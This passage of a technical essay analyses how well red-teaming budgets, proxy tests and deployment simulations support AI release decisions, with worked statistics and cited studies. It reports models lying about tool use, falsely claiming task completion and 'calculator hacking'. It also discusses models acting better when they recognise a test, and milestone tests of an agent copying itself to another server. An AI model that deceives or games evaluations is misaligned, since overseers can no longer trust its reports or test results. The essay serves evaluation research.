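The assumption that cases are independent is the hardest to carry over. Giving one patient a heart drug doesn't change what the drug does for the next patient, but the effect of releasing a model depends on which other models people can already use. Anthropic gives this as a reason for changing its policy, arguing that if one company paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". OpenAI's policy allows it to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a highly capable system without comparable ones,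 provided that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk and that OpenAI stays more protective than the rival. Such reasoning can be self-serving, since every developer can point to the others. But holding one model back doesn't keep people from using similar models, and an estimate of τ_Y that ignores this will be wrong.

Companies that test many small product changes face a milder version of the same problem. In *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025) compared rules for launching changes at Netflix by the total return each would have brought on the outcome the company cares about. This is close to adding up surrogate gain over many decisions. On 123 past experiments, they estimated that a new rule would have raised the return by about 33%, though the result fell just short of significance at the usual 5% level. Netflix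 adopted the rule. Their method assumes that launching one change doesn't alter the effect of another, which they consider reasonable for modest changes to different parts of a service. The assumption is much less reasonable for AI models, because each new version replaces or builds on the last. Netflix also had outcome data for every option it tested, while an AI developer has none for the models it held back.

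### The treatment budget and the testing budget

The treatment budget, λ, limits how many cases can receive a scarce action. Release is rarely scarce, because a developer with five good models could release all five. Deep red teaming and building safeguards for a particular model are scarce.

Under OpenAI's policy, every covered model goes through "scalable evaluations", automated tests that OpenAI describes as measuring proxies for dangerous capability. An internal safety group reviews the results and may ask for a "deep dive", which can include red teaming by human experts or laboratory studies in biology. The results of the cheap tests therefore influence which models get the expensive ones. In this decision, the action is deep red teaming, and its effect on the outcome is the harm the developer prevents by finding and fixing faults. When the developer later decides whether to release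 the model, the red-teaming results become the proxy.

The testing budget, n, limits how precisely the developer can measure a proxy. A developer that makes 50 attempts to draw out a harmful answer gets a rougher estimate of the success rate than one that makes 5,000. Xu and colleagues' definition of regret compares the best rule with a rule based on the proxy's exact average effects, so it doesn't account for n.

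A developer may have enough computing power to run a million automated attacks on each of ten models, but only enough biologists to examine two of them. Or it may have a single model to examine and only a week to do it.

The two budgets interact when a developer divides its tests among several candidate models. With 20,000 attempts, it could make 2,000 on each of ten models or 10,000 on each of two. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) studies this trade-off for product experiments and finds that a company with a good proxy should run more experiments and make each one smaller. Once its existing experiments are large enough to detect a worthwhile effect, the company gains more by starting another than by enlarging them.

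That advice may not carry over to safety tests. Chou proves the result for ordinary standards of evidence, down to a one-sided significance level of about 0.8%, and says that under a stricter standard, enlarging existing experiments may be better. Chou also assumes that effects are centred on zero, so large gains are as common as equally large losses. A developer that fears one very bad release more than missing many good ones doesn't meet that assumption and would probably want a stricter standard.

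### Sending the red team to the wrong models

A proxy can direct experts to the wrong models even if every candidate would benefit from red teaming. Suppose a developer has five candidate models and enough experts to examine two, so λ is 40%. The developer assigns the experts to the two models on which automated attacks succeed most often.

| Candidate | Automated attacks that succeed | Harm prevented by deep red teaming |
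|---|---|---|
| General chat assistant | 12% | 2 |
| Homework tutor | 9% | 3 |
| Customer service agent | 6% | 5 |
| Programming agent | 3% | 8 |
| Biology research assistant | 1% | 12 |

The experts examine the chat assistant and the tutor and prevent 5 units of harm. They would have prevented 20 by examining the programming agent and the biology assistant, so the regret is 15, or 3 per candidate. Examining two models picked at random would have prevented 12 units on average.

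This is the reversed ranking in Xu and colleagues' third counterexample, and it could easily arise in practice. Automated attacks find crude faults, which the developer can often repair without an expert. They find little in the biology assistant, where a biologist would find most, because the judge model can't tell a dangerous laboratory protocol from a harmless one.

OpenAI's procedure allows this mistake. If a model's automated scores stay below levels set in advance, the safety group may conclude that the model lacks the dangerous capability and recommend nothing further. The policy partly guards against this by letting the group request a deep dive whenever it needs more evidence, and by using periodic deep dives to check the automated tests. Those checks would be most useful if some of them covered models with low scores.

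A ranking can also go wrong because the judge makes different mistakes on different models. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) give an example of two systems on which half of all attacks succeed. The judge grades answers correctly 80% of the time on both, but the expected success rate based on its grades is 46% for one system and 60% for the other.

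Those figures arise if the judge recognises 76% of successful attacks on the first system and wrongly counts 16% of failed ones as successes, which gives (0.76 × 50%) + (0.16 × 50%) = 46%. On the second system, it recognises 90% and wrongly counts 30%, which gives 60%. A developer with one red team would send it to the second system, even though attacks succeed half the time on both. The first system could be much more vulnerable than the second and still look safer, because attacks on it would have to succeed 73% of the time before its measured rate also reached 60%.

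Running more attacks would only make the false difference look more certain. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a similar case with a real model. In an earlier study, judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but they rarely made this error with other models.

### One unsafe model in ten

The release decision depends as much on the relative losses from the two mistakes as on the proxy. The loss ratio, L, is the loss from a false release divided by the loss from a false hold. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) uses L to derive the rule that a developer should release a model only if the odds that it is unsafe, given the evidence, are at most 1 to L. If a false release is 100 times as bad as a false hold, those odds must be at most 1 to 100.

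Suppose that one candidate model in ten is unsafe, meaning that releasing it would do more harm than good. A false release costs 100 and a false hold costs 1. The proxy is a set of safety tests that flags 80% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. For 1,000 models:

| | Pass | Flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Safe | 810 | 90 | 900 |
| Total | 830 | 170 | 1,000 |

The tests classify 890 of the 1,000 models correctly, an accuracy of 89%. The correlation between being flagged and being unsafe is about 0.56. A developer might well be satisfied with these results and release every model that passes.

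The next table compares this rule with two that ignore the tests. Someone who knew which models were unsafe would lose nothing, so each rule's regret equals its loss.

| Rule | False releases | False holds | Loss per model if L = 100 | Loss per model if L = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release everything | 100 | 0 | 10.00 | 0.50 |
| Release what passes | 20 | 90 | 2.09 | 0.19 |
| Hold everything | 0 | 900 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

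With L = 100, releasing the models that pass gives a total loss of (20 × 100) + (90 × 1) = 2,090, or 2.09 per model. Holding every model gives a loss of only 0.90 per model, so the developer would do better to abandon the tests and release nothing. This is true even though the tests are informative, since releasing 830 models at random would give a loss of about 8.45 per model, about four times the loss from releasing the 830 that pass.

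Kaur's rule requires the odds that a model is unsafe to be 1 to 100, and a pass doesn't lower them that far. Of the 830 models that pass, 20 are unsafe, so the odds are about 1 to 40, down from 1 to 9 before the test.

Releasing the models that pass is better than holding every model only if the tests let through fewer than 8.1% of unsafe models, and these tests let through 20%. Holding every model gives a loss of 900, and false holds already account for a loss of 90, so false releases must add less than 810. At a loss of 100 each, that means fewer than 8.1 false releases among the 100 unsafe models.

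With L = 5 the same tests are very useful, even though their correlation with safety has not changed. Releasing only the models that pass gives an average loss of 0.19 per model, compared with 0.50 for releasing every model and 0.90 for holding every model back. Releasing only those that pass is the best of the three rules when L is between about 1.1 and 40.5.

The base rate of unsafe models also matters. If only one model in 100 is unsafe and L is again 100, a developer that releases only the models that pass loses about 0.30 per model on average, compared with about 1 under either of the other rules. The tests, which were not worth using at the higher base rate, now reduce the loss by more than two thirds. But their correlation with safety has fallen from 0.56 to 0.23, because most of the models they flag are now safe, so a developer who judged them by correlation would wrongly conclude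 that they had become less useful.

A developer can also lower its loss by setting a stricter pass mark, even if this makes the tests less accurate. Suppose again that one model in ten is unsafe and L = 100, and that the stricter mark flags 95% of unsafe models and 30% of safe ones. Accuracy falls to 72.5% and the correlation to about 0.4. But the developer now makes only five false releases per 1,000 models, and its loss falls from 2.09 to 0.77 per model, slightly better than holding everything.

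A proxy's value for decisions therefore depends on how strongly it correlates with the outcome, how common unsafe models are, and how large a loss each of the two mistakes causes. It also depends on the developer's other options. Suppose safeguards reduce the loss from releasing an unsafe model from 100 to 10, but make a safe model slightly less useful, a loss of 0.2. With the original tests, releasing every model that passes with these safeguards added and holding the rest gives an average loss of 0.45 per model, half the loss from holding everything. A test too weak to justify an unrestricted release may still be good enough for choosing between a restricted release and none.

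These calculations need a value for L, and people may disagree about it for reasons unrelated to evidence. If a false release causes a loss of 5 to the developer and 95 to other people, the developer minimizes its own loss by releasing every model that passes. Its loss is then 0.19 per model, while the total loss to everyone, including the developer, is 2.09. Better statistics would not remove this conflict, although a test that missed very few unsafe models would reduce it.

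### Measuring the wrong thing, and measuring it with too few tests

So far the tests have had fixed error rates. In practice, some errors arise because the proxy differs from the outcome, and others because the developer ran too few tests to measure the proxy well. Regret can be split in the same way. Write V for the average net benefit of following a rule, and consider these three:

- π_Y is the outcome-optimal rule.
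- π_S is the proxy-based rule with the proxy measured exactly, as if the developer could run unlimited tests.
- π_S,n is the rule the developer actually follows, based on n tests.

The total regret is then

V(π_Y) − V(π_S,n) = [V(π_Y) − V(π_S)] + [V(π_S) − V(π_S,n)]

The first bracket is the surrogate regret of Xu and colleagues, the loss from measuring the wrong thing. The second is the loss from measuring it with only n tests. More tests bring π_S,n closer to π_S, which shrinks the second bracket towards zero but leaves the first unchanged, because the first doesn't depend on n.

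The first bracket can be large even after a perfect test result. Kaur points out that a clean result on test prompts puts no upper limit on harm in use unless one assumes the two are linked. The requests that cause harm might be almost absent from the tests but very common among users. Only a different measurement, or a different rule for acting on the measurement, can help with this problem.

Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, give a formula that shows both sources of error. They define the quality of a proxy as the correlation between its measured effect and the true effect on the outcome, across many experiments. It equals

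alignment ÷ √(1 + noise)

Alignment is the correlation the proxy would have if it were measured exactly. Noise is the variance of the measurement error divided by the variance of the proxy's true effects across experiments, and it is proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of tests. If alignment is 0.6 and noise is 1, the proxy's quality is 0.42. Running four times as many tests raises the quality to 0.54, but it can't exceed 0.6 however many tests are run.

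The best proxy can therefore change with the size of the budget. Suppose expert red teaming has an alignment of 0.9, but the developer can run so few attempts that the noise is 8. Automated attacks have an alignment of 0.5 and noise of 0.25, which gives them the higher quality, 0.45 against 0.30. With 100 times as many tests of each, expert red teaming has the higher quality, 0.87 against 0.50. Because quality is a correlation, it doesn't take L into account and can mislead a developer for whom one mistake is much worse than the other.

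If the developer can observe part of the outcome itself, perhaps in a staged release, it can combine that evidence with the proxy. Chou proposes a weighted average of the estimated effects on the proxy and on the outcome. The proxy gets most of the weight in small experiments, where the outcome is too noisy to use. Its weight falls to zero as the experiment grows, which gradually removes the loss from relying on the proxy. In simulations where the true effects had a correlation of 0.8, this average gave higher returns than either measure alone. It would help less with rare and severe harms, which a small staged release is unlikely to reveal.

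Adding tests can also change what a developer measures. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a study that compared two attack methods, one given a single try at each harmful request and the other counted as successful if any of 392 tries worked. The reported success rates were 31% and 89%. But an attack that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. If a developer counts a request as a failure whenever any try succeeds, a larger testing budget makes every model look worse. Extra tests reduce the second bracket only if they repeat measurements of the same quantity.

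### When more tests make decisions worse

The first bracket can't be negative, because no rule does better than the outcome-optimal one. The second is negative when the exact proxy leads to such bad decisions that errors in measuring it improve them.

With the five candidates for red teaming, choosing by the exact success rate of automated attacks prevents 5 units of harm, and choosing at random prevents 12. If the developer ran so few attacks that its ranking was almost random, it would prevent nearly 12 units. Each additional attack would bring the ranking closer to the exact one and the harm prevented closer to 5.

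Chou and colleagues derive a formula that covers the same possibility for launch decisions. Suppose a company launches every change with a positive measured effect on the proxy, and that the true effects follow a normal distribution centred on zero. Its average return is then proportional to

C ÷ √(v + w/n)

where C is the covariance between true effects on the proxy and on the outcome, v is the variance of the true effects on the proxy, and w/n is the measurement error. More tests make the bottom of the fraction smaller. If C is positive, this raises the return. If C is negative, the return is a loss, and more tests make the loss larger.

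This can happen even when the proxy is informative, as the tests clearly are in the one-in-ten example. Suppose that "pass" means a true failure rate below 1% on the test prompts, and that the developer releases a model only when it is 95% confident of this. By Kaur's calculation, that takes at least 299 tests with no failures. A developer with a budget of 200 tests can never be confident enough, so it holds back every model and loses 0.90 per model. With unlimited tests, it would release exactly the models that pass.

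| Part of the regret, per model | L = 100 | L = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring the wrong thing, V(π_Y) − V(π_S) | 2.09 | 0.19 |
| Too few tests, V(π_S) − V(π_S,n) | −1.19 | 0.71 |
| Total | 0.90 | 0.90 |

When a false release causes a loss of 5, most of the regret comes from having too few tests, and a larger budget could reduce the loss by up to 0.71 per model. When that figure is 100, limited testing keeps the developer from relying on a pass mark it shouldn't trust, and unlimited testing would more than double the developer's loss. To avoid this, the developer would need to change the rule before buying more tests, either by using the stricter pass mark or by adding safeguards to the models that pass.

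## How much can a limited red-teaming budget establish?

Suppose a red team tries n times to make a model produce something harmful and never succeeds. If each attempt independently has a probability p of producing a harmful output, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper limit on the harm rate of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

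If ten testers make 3,000 attempts in three weeks and get no harmful outputs, they can therefore put an upper limit of 0.1% on the harm rate. The same result on AdvBench, a public benchmark of 520 harmful requests, gives a limit of 0.57%, or one in 174. These limits are loose for a widely used model. At the 0.1% limit, a service that handled 100 million requests a day, all like the ones tested, would produce 100,000 harmful outputs a day.

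The 95% means that a model with a harm rate above 3/n would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. It is easy to misread as a 95% chance that the harm rate is below 3/n. To estimate how likely the model is to be unsafe, the developer also has to take into account how likely that was before the tests.

### Weighing a clean result

Kaur does this by comparing two hypotheses. Under one, the model is unsafe and has a harm rate of pᵤ on the test prompts. Under the other, it is acceptable and has a lower rate, pₛ. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is

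Λ = [(1 − pᵤ) / (1 − pₛ)]ⁿ

The likelihood ratio Λ is the probability that an unsafe model produces a clean result, divided by the probability that an acceptable model does. Multiplying the prior odds that the model is unsafe by Λ gives the odds after a clean result. A value near 1 leaves the odds almost unchanged, and a value near 0 is strong evidence that the model is acceptable.

How small Λ has to be depends on the loss ratio, L. If a false hold costs 1, releasing the model has an expected loss of L times the probability that it is unsafe, and holding it has an expected loss equal to the probability that it is acceptable. This is why Kaur's rule allows a release only at odds of 1 to L or lower. Those odds are the prior odds times Λ, so the condition becomes

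Λ ≤ τ, where τ = 1 / (L × prior odds)

With L = 100 and one model in ten unsafe, the prior odds are 1 to 9 and τ is 0.09. With L = 5, τ is 1.8. A threshold above 1 means the developer would release the model without testing it, and would hold it only if tests produced enough evidence that it was unsafe.

The number of clean prompts needed follows from setting Λ equal to τ:

n = ln τ / ln[(1 − pᵤ) / (1 − pₛ)] ≈ −ln τ / (pᵤ − pₛ)

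The table applies this to τ = 0.09. Like most of Kaur's examples, it sets the acceptable rate at half the unsafe one.

| Harm rate if unsafe | Harm rate if acceptable | Chance that an unsafe model is clean on 520 prompts | Λ for 520 clean prompts | Clean prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.07 | 478 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 59% | 0.77 | 4,813 |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 95% | 0.97 | 48,156 |
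| 0.001% | 0.0005% | 99.5% | 0.997 | 481,586 |

A benchmark of 520 prompts is large enough for the first row of the table but nearly useless for the last two. The number of prompts needed also depends on the gap between the two rates being compared. It takes 240 clean prompts to distinguish a 1% rate from no harm at all, and about 2,400 to distinguish it from 0.9%.

### Allowing some failures

A clean result may justify a release, but acceptable models seldom produce one. A model with a harm rate of 0.5% has a 9% chance of completing 478 prompts without a failure. A developer that required a clean result would hold 91% of acceptable models, and its average loss would be 0.90 per model, the same as if it held every model. The losses are equal because τ is the point at which releasing and holding are equally good.

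The developer can do better by running more prompts and tolerating a few failures. An unsafe model is twice as likely as an acceptable one to fail on any given prompt, so each failure roughly doubles the odds that the model is unsafe. About 139 more prompts without a failure bring the odds back down. The next table shows the best rule for three budgets, again with one model in ten unsafe and L = 100.

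| Prompts | Failures allowed | Unsafe models released | Acceptable models held | Loss per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 478 | 0 | 0.8% | 91% | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 1.0% | 74% | 0.76 |
| 5,000 | 32 | 0.4% | 7% | 0.11 |

The extra prompts mainly prevent false holds. The example assumes that the harm rate on the test prompts alone determines whether a model is unsafe, so all of the loss here comes from running too few tests. If the rates were a tenth as high, similar results would take about ten times as many prompts.

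Comparing two models directly also takes many prompts. Kaur calculates that a developer needs about 3,679 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. The eight public test suites Kaur examined have between 250 and 2,100 prompts, so none is large enough.

### Harm rates too low to certify

The formula for n can also be turned around. If the developer can run at most N independent tests, and the acceptable rate is r times the unsafe one, a clean result can reach the threshold only if the unsafe rate is above about

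−ln τ / [N × (1 − r)]

With τ = 0.09 and r = 0.5, this minimum is about one in 21,000 for 100,000 tests and 0.16% for the ten testers' 3,000 attempts. If a model would still be unsafe at a failure rate below the minimum, even a perfect test record doesn't justify releasing it.

Kaur argues that if a danger lies below the line, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular danger, such as help with making biological weapons, lies below it, because the true rates are disputed and mostly unmeasured.

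A developer can also use a stricter judge that counts borderline answers as failures. This judge will find more failures, perhaps raising the measured rate enough that a test with no failures would be informative. But it also changes the proxy, and counting borderline answers is useful only if models that give fewer of them also cause serious harm less often.

When harm is rare, one failure is stronger evidence than a clean result. With 520 prompts and rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean result lowers the odds that the model is unsafe by 23%, while a single failure raises them by 54%. The two carry equal weight when the unsafe rate is about

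ln(1/r) / [2n × (1 − r)]

For 520 prompts and r = 0.5, this rate is 0.13%. An unsafe model with that failure rate would fail about 0.7 times on average over the whole run. Below that rate, one failure outweighs a clean result.

Above that rate, Kaur finds that a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure, by a factor of 1.4 if an unsafe model fails on 1% of prompts. The arithmetic is right, but the comparison is easy to misunderstand, because at 1% both results are evidence that the model is acceptable. An unsafe model would fail about five times in 520 prompts, so a single failure is fewer than expected and lowers the odds that the model is unsafe by 85%. With 520 prompts, a single failure counts against the model only if an unsafe model's failure rate is below about 0.27%.

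A failure that testers can reproduce also shows that the model can produce the harmful output, while a clean result is only weak evidence about whether it can. If the testers' procedure had a 1% chance of reporting such a failure by mistake, a reported failure would multiply the odds that the model has the capability by 100.

### Why attack success rate is not enough

The same reasoning applies to skilled red teaming. If a procedure succeeds against an unsafe model with probability q₁ and against an acceptable one with probability q₀, then q₁ and q₀ replace pᵤ and pₛ in the formula for Λ. An attack success rate is meant to estimate q₁, but Kaur's hypothetical pairs of rates show why q₁ alone doesn't determine how much a clean result is worth.

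| Success against unsafe models (q₁) | Success against acceptable models (q₀) | Λ for one clean campaign | Clean campaigns needed for τ = 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.11 | 2 |
| 90% | 85% | 0.67 | 6 |
| 90% | 90% | 1 | No number is enough |

If a developer reported only how often the three procedures succeed against unsafe models, they would look equally powerful. But the last succeeds just as often against acceptable models, so its result doesn't help testers tell which kind they have. One clean campaign of the first kind provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts from a benchmark with failure rates of 0.1% for unsafe models and 0.05% for acceptable ones. The caption to Kaur's table puts the difference between the first two procedures at two orders of magnitude, but the table's figures imply that a campaign of the first kind provides only about five times as much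 evidence as one of the second.

To measure q₁, a developer has to run the procedure on a model it knows to be dangerous, perhaps one it has trained to be so. Kaur observes that laboratories often build such models but almost never report how often their red teams succeed against them. Measuring q₀ is harder, because it requires a model the developer already knows to be acceptable. Both figures can be misleading if the model under test recognises the test and behaves better than usual. The real q₁ is then lower than the one measured on the reference model, and a clean result is weaker evidence than it appears.

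If an expert makes 100 attempts and chooses each in light of the last, they count as one trial because they depend on each other. An independent trial has to start from scratch, with a different person or random seed and no shared information. The ten testers' 3,000 attempts might therefore amount to only ten trials, or fewer if the testers exchanged notes. By the exact version of the rule of three, ten trials without a successful attack leave up to a 26% chance, at 95% confidence, that the next one would succeed. These ten trials may still be stronger evidence than 3,000 fixed prompts if the testers are much better at breaking unsafe models than acceptable ones.

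### Related prompts and repeated replies

Fixed prompts are often not independent either. Benchmark authors typically write many variations on a few templates, and a model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the others. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of observations by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With families of 25 and a correlation of just 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones. The 478 clean prompts needed in the earlier example become about 1,600. Kaur warns that this is an approximation, and recommends a statistical model that includes the correlation directly when a developer reports a confidence limit.

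Asking for several replies to each prompt creates the same problem. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) separates the probability that an agent succeeds at a given task from the choice of tasks. Repeating the same tasks can measure the average for that benchmark to any precision, but it adds no new tasks. If replies to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, 100 replies to each of 50 prompts provide only about as much information as 99 independent observations.

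Published results often leave out the information needed for this correction. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that four of 328 prompts drew a response worse than a standard refusal. Kaur calculated a 95% confidence interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt but didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers can't calculate the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience.

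### Estimating rare harms with an altered model

Some researchers have tried to get around these limits by making rare failures more common and then correcting for the change, mainly through importance sampling. Suppose the real model gives a certain kind of harmful reply with probability one in 10,000, and an altered version gives it with probability one in ten. Each such reply from the altered version then counts as one thousandth of a failure. If 50 of 500 replies from the altered version are harmful, the estimated rate for the real model is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. Five hundred replies from the real model would probably all be harmless, and would support only an upper limit of 0.6%.

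Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, made versions of five small open-weight models that were more likely to give harmful replies. They took the average difference between a model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) on harmful and harmless examples, then added that difference to the activations as the model wrote. Their tests used 313 undisguised harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark.

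Llama-3.1-8B answered only 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave one reply to each and always chose the most likely next word. When the researchers sampled 10,000 replies per request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them. With the altered models, the researchers needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies to get estimates close to those from plain sampling, for harmful-reply rates down to about one in 10,000.

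Each estimate applies only to one exact wording. When Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 non-adversarial rewordings of each request, the harm rates often shifted by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated rate was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. Importance sampling greatly reduces the number of replies needed per prompt, but the developer still needs a wide range of prompts. The method also relies on a judge model to recognise harm and requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers often lack.

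In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability of much rarer events by retraining the model's weights. Training needs a signal to guide the model towards the event before the event has ever occurred. If the feared event is an agent deleting a database without permission, the signal might be the probability that the agent issues a delete command. Training also penalises the altered model for moving too far from the original, because it might otherwise produce one version of the event repeatedly and miss the others.

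The researchers checked their estimates on events whose true probability they could calculate accurately, such as whether a particular word fragment appears in a passage. For events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in ten million, in passages of 50 fragments from the small model GPT-2, about 1,100 samples were enough to get within a factor of ten of the true probability 95% of the time. Plain sampling would have needed about 92 million. Even counting the training of the altered model, the method was more than 800 times as efficient on average.

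The gains were much smaller for events that required three fragments to appear, at most 35-fold once training is included. Some of those events were common enough that plain sampling was more efficient. The gains were smaller partly because none of the three-fragment events was rarer than about one in a million, but Yang and colleagues also found that events that can happen in many different orders are harder to cover. A real safety failure, such as a convincing but dangerous set of instructions, can take far more forms than these events can.

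The main danger of using an altered model to justify a release is that it may never produce some kind of failure that the real model is capable of. The estimate will then probably be too low, and the samples may give no sign of it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their diagnostics can't certify coverage of failures they haven't observed.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) leave the model unchanged in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. They generate many replies in parallel and pause at intervals to group the unfinished ones by how likely they seem to turn harmful. They then copy replies in small groups and drop some from large ones, adjusting each reply's weight so that every group keeps the same total probability. The estimate is correct on average however they form the groups, but poor grouping makes it noisy.

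They compared their method with that of Angell and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B, using equal numbers of samples and three categories of harm. The older method's estimates were off by 31% to 129%, while the best version of the new method was off by 14% to 26%. The harm rates in this comparison were between 0.25% and 3.8%, so it provides little evidence about the rarer failures for which importance sampling should help most. On a story-writing task with a rate of about one in 80,000, the new method needed roughly half as many samples as plain sampling, a far smaller gain than Yang and colleagues reported for events that were easier to define.

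For a developer with a high loss ratio, underestimating a risk is worse than overestimating it by the same factor. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that this asymmetry can change which estimation method is best. On very small models and events as rare as one in a billion, some methods often returned exactly zero, which a developer could mistake for safety. Of the two strongest methods, the less biased one usually did better when errors in both directions counted about equally, but the other could do better when underestimates counted for much more, because it tended to overestimate.

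### Breaking a long task into milestones

Evaluators can also run fewer tests by dividing a harmful task into steps. To copy itself to another computer, for example, an agent might have to rent a server, install software and start a new copy. The evaluator starts the agent at each step, as if it had completed the earlier ones, and runs it several times. If the agent has at most a 10% chance of completing each of four steps, its chance of completing all four is at most one in 10,000.

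Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, applied this idea to results that Phuong and colleagues published in 2024. Two Gemini models had each failed all ten attempts at each of the four milestones in one task. At 97.5% confidence, forty failures in forty attempts at the whole task would put an upper bound of 8.8% on a model's chance of success. Forty failures spread over the four milestones put the upper bound on passing all four in a row at about 1 in 16,600, at the same confidence. Reaching that bound by testing the whole task would take about 61,000 attempts, all of them failures.

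An agent in use may try many times, so Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues asked how many attempts they could allow, based on the same 40 runs, while keeping the chance of completing the task below 1%. They counted each try at a single milestone as one attempt. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the limit is 169 attempts, or 185 with a computer-assisted proof. If the agent keeps its progress, the limit is only ten.

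Whether a failure erases progress matters more as the number of attempts grows. To show that the chance of completing a four-step task over a million attempts is below one in 10,000, an evaluator needs about 1,200 clean test runs if each failure erases all progress, and about 16 million if failures erase none. An agent that saves files and notes between attempts is probably closer to the second case.

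These figures also depend on the assumption that the agent's chance of reaching each milestone in real use is never higher than in the prepared test, whatever has happened before. The test runs don't check this. An agent that learns from its failures would violate the assumption, and the calculation doesn't cover an agent that finds a way around a milestone.

Multiplying the success rates of individual steps can also be invalid when the steps succeed for the same reason. Suppose that in 5% of cases the agent finds a password that makes both steps of a two-step task succeed, and that otherwise both fail. Testing each step from a fresh start would give a 5% success rate, and multiplying would give 0.25% for the whole task instead of the true 5%. Højmark and colleagues reported in 2024 that milestone-based estimates can be lower than agents' actual success rates on complete tasks.

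## Do cheap pre-release tests predict what happens after release?

Running more tests gives a more precise failure rate on the test prompts, but a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how it will behave in use. Developers can check how well their tests predict this by recording forecasts before a release and comparing them with what happens afterwards. OpenAI has published an unusually detailed version of such a comparison for its GPT-5 models.

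### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested a method that works as follows:

1. Take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Have another model, GPT-5 Thinking, grade each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
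4. After the release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Eleven of the 20 categories cover disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's output or falsely claiming to have finished a task. One is "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something.

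The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4), held between August 2025 and March 2026. The researchers left out business accounts, the coding tool Codex and software that calls the models directly, so the results describe ordinary chat.

The researchers made their forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect. They registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before its release, then replaced them on April 20 after making the simulation more realistic. GPT-5.4 was in use by then, but nobody on the team looked at the production figures until the next day, so they couldn't fit the new forecasts to the results. However, anyone deciding in March whether to release the model would have had only the first forecasts.

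The researchers compared the method with two simpler ones. The first uses "challenging prompts", which are real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company relies on these for launch decisions and for system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models. The second assumes that each kind of misbehaviour will be as common as it was with the previous model.

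### What the forecasts got right

Across the three launches and 20 categories, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

The simulation was also good at predicting whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common. Among disallowed-content categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, it got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for challenging prompts. In three of their six misses, the challenging prompts predicted no direction because no model failed on the extremism prompts. Excluding those three cases narrows the gap to 9 of 10 for the simulation and 7 of 10 for challenging prompts. It is still fair to count the ties as misses, because a test that no model fails is useless for choosing between models.

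The simulation can also reveal misbehaviour that nobody thought to test for. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that an automated search of the simulated replies would have caught it before release. This is limited evidence that the search would catch other new misbehaviour, because calculator hacking was fairly common and was the only new misbehaviour they know of in these launches.

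### Why a high correlation can add little

For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. It was closer to the actual rate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The table shows rates per 100,000 replies for six categories.

| Misbehaviour | Rate with GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate with GPT-5.4 | Closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
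| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | Simulation |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | Simulation |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | Simulation |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | No change |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | No change |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | No change |

The simulation underestimated calculator hacking 21-fold. Assuming no change would have underestimated it about threefold.

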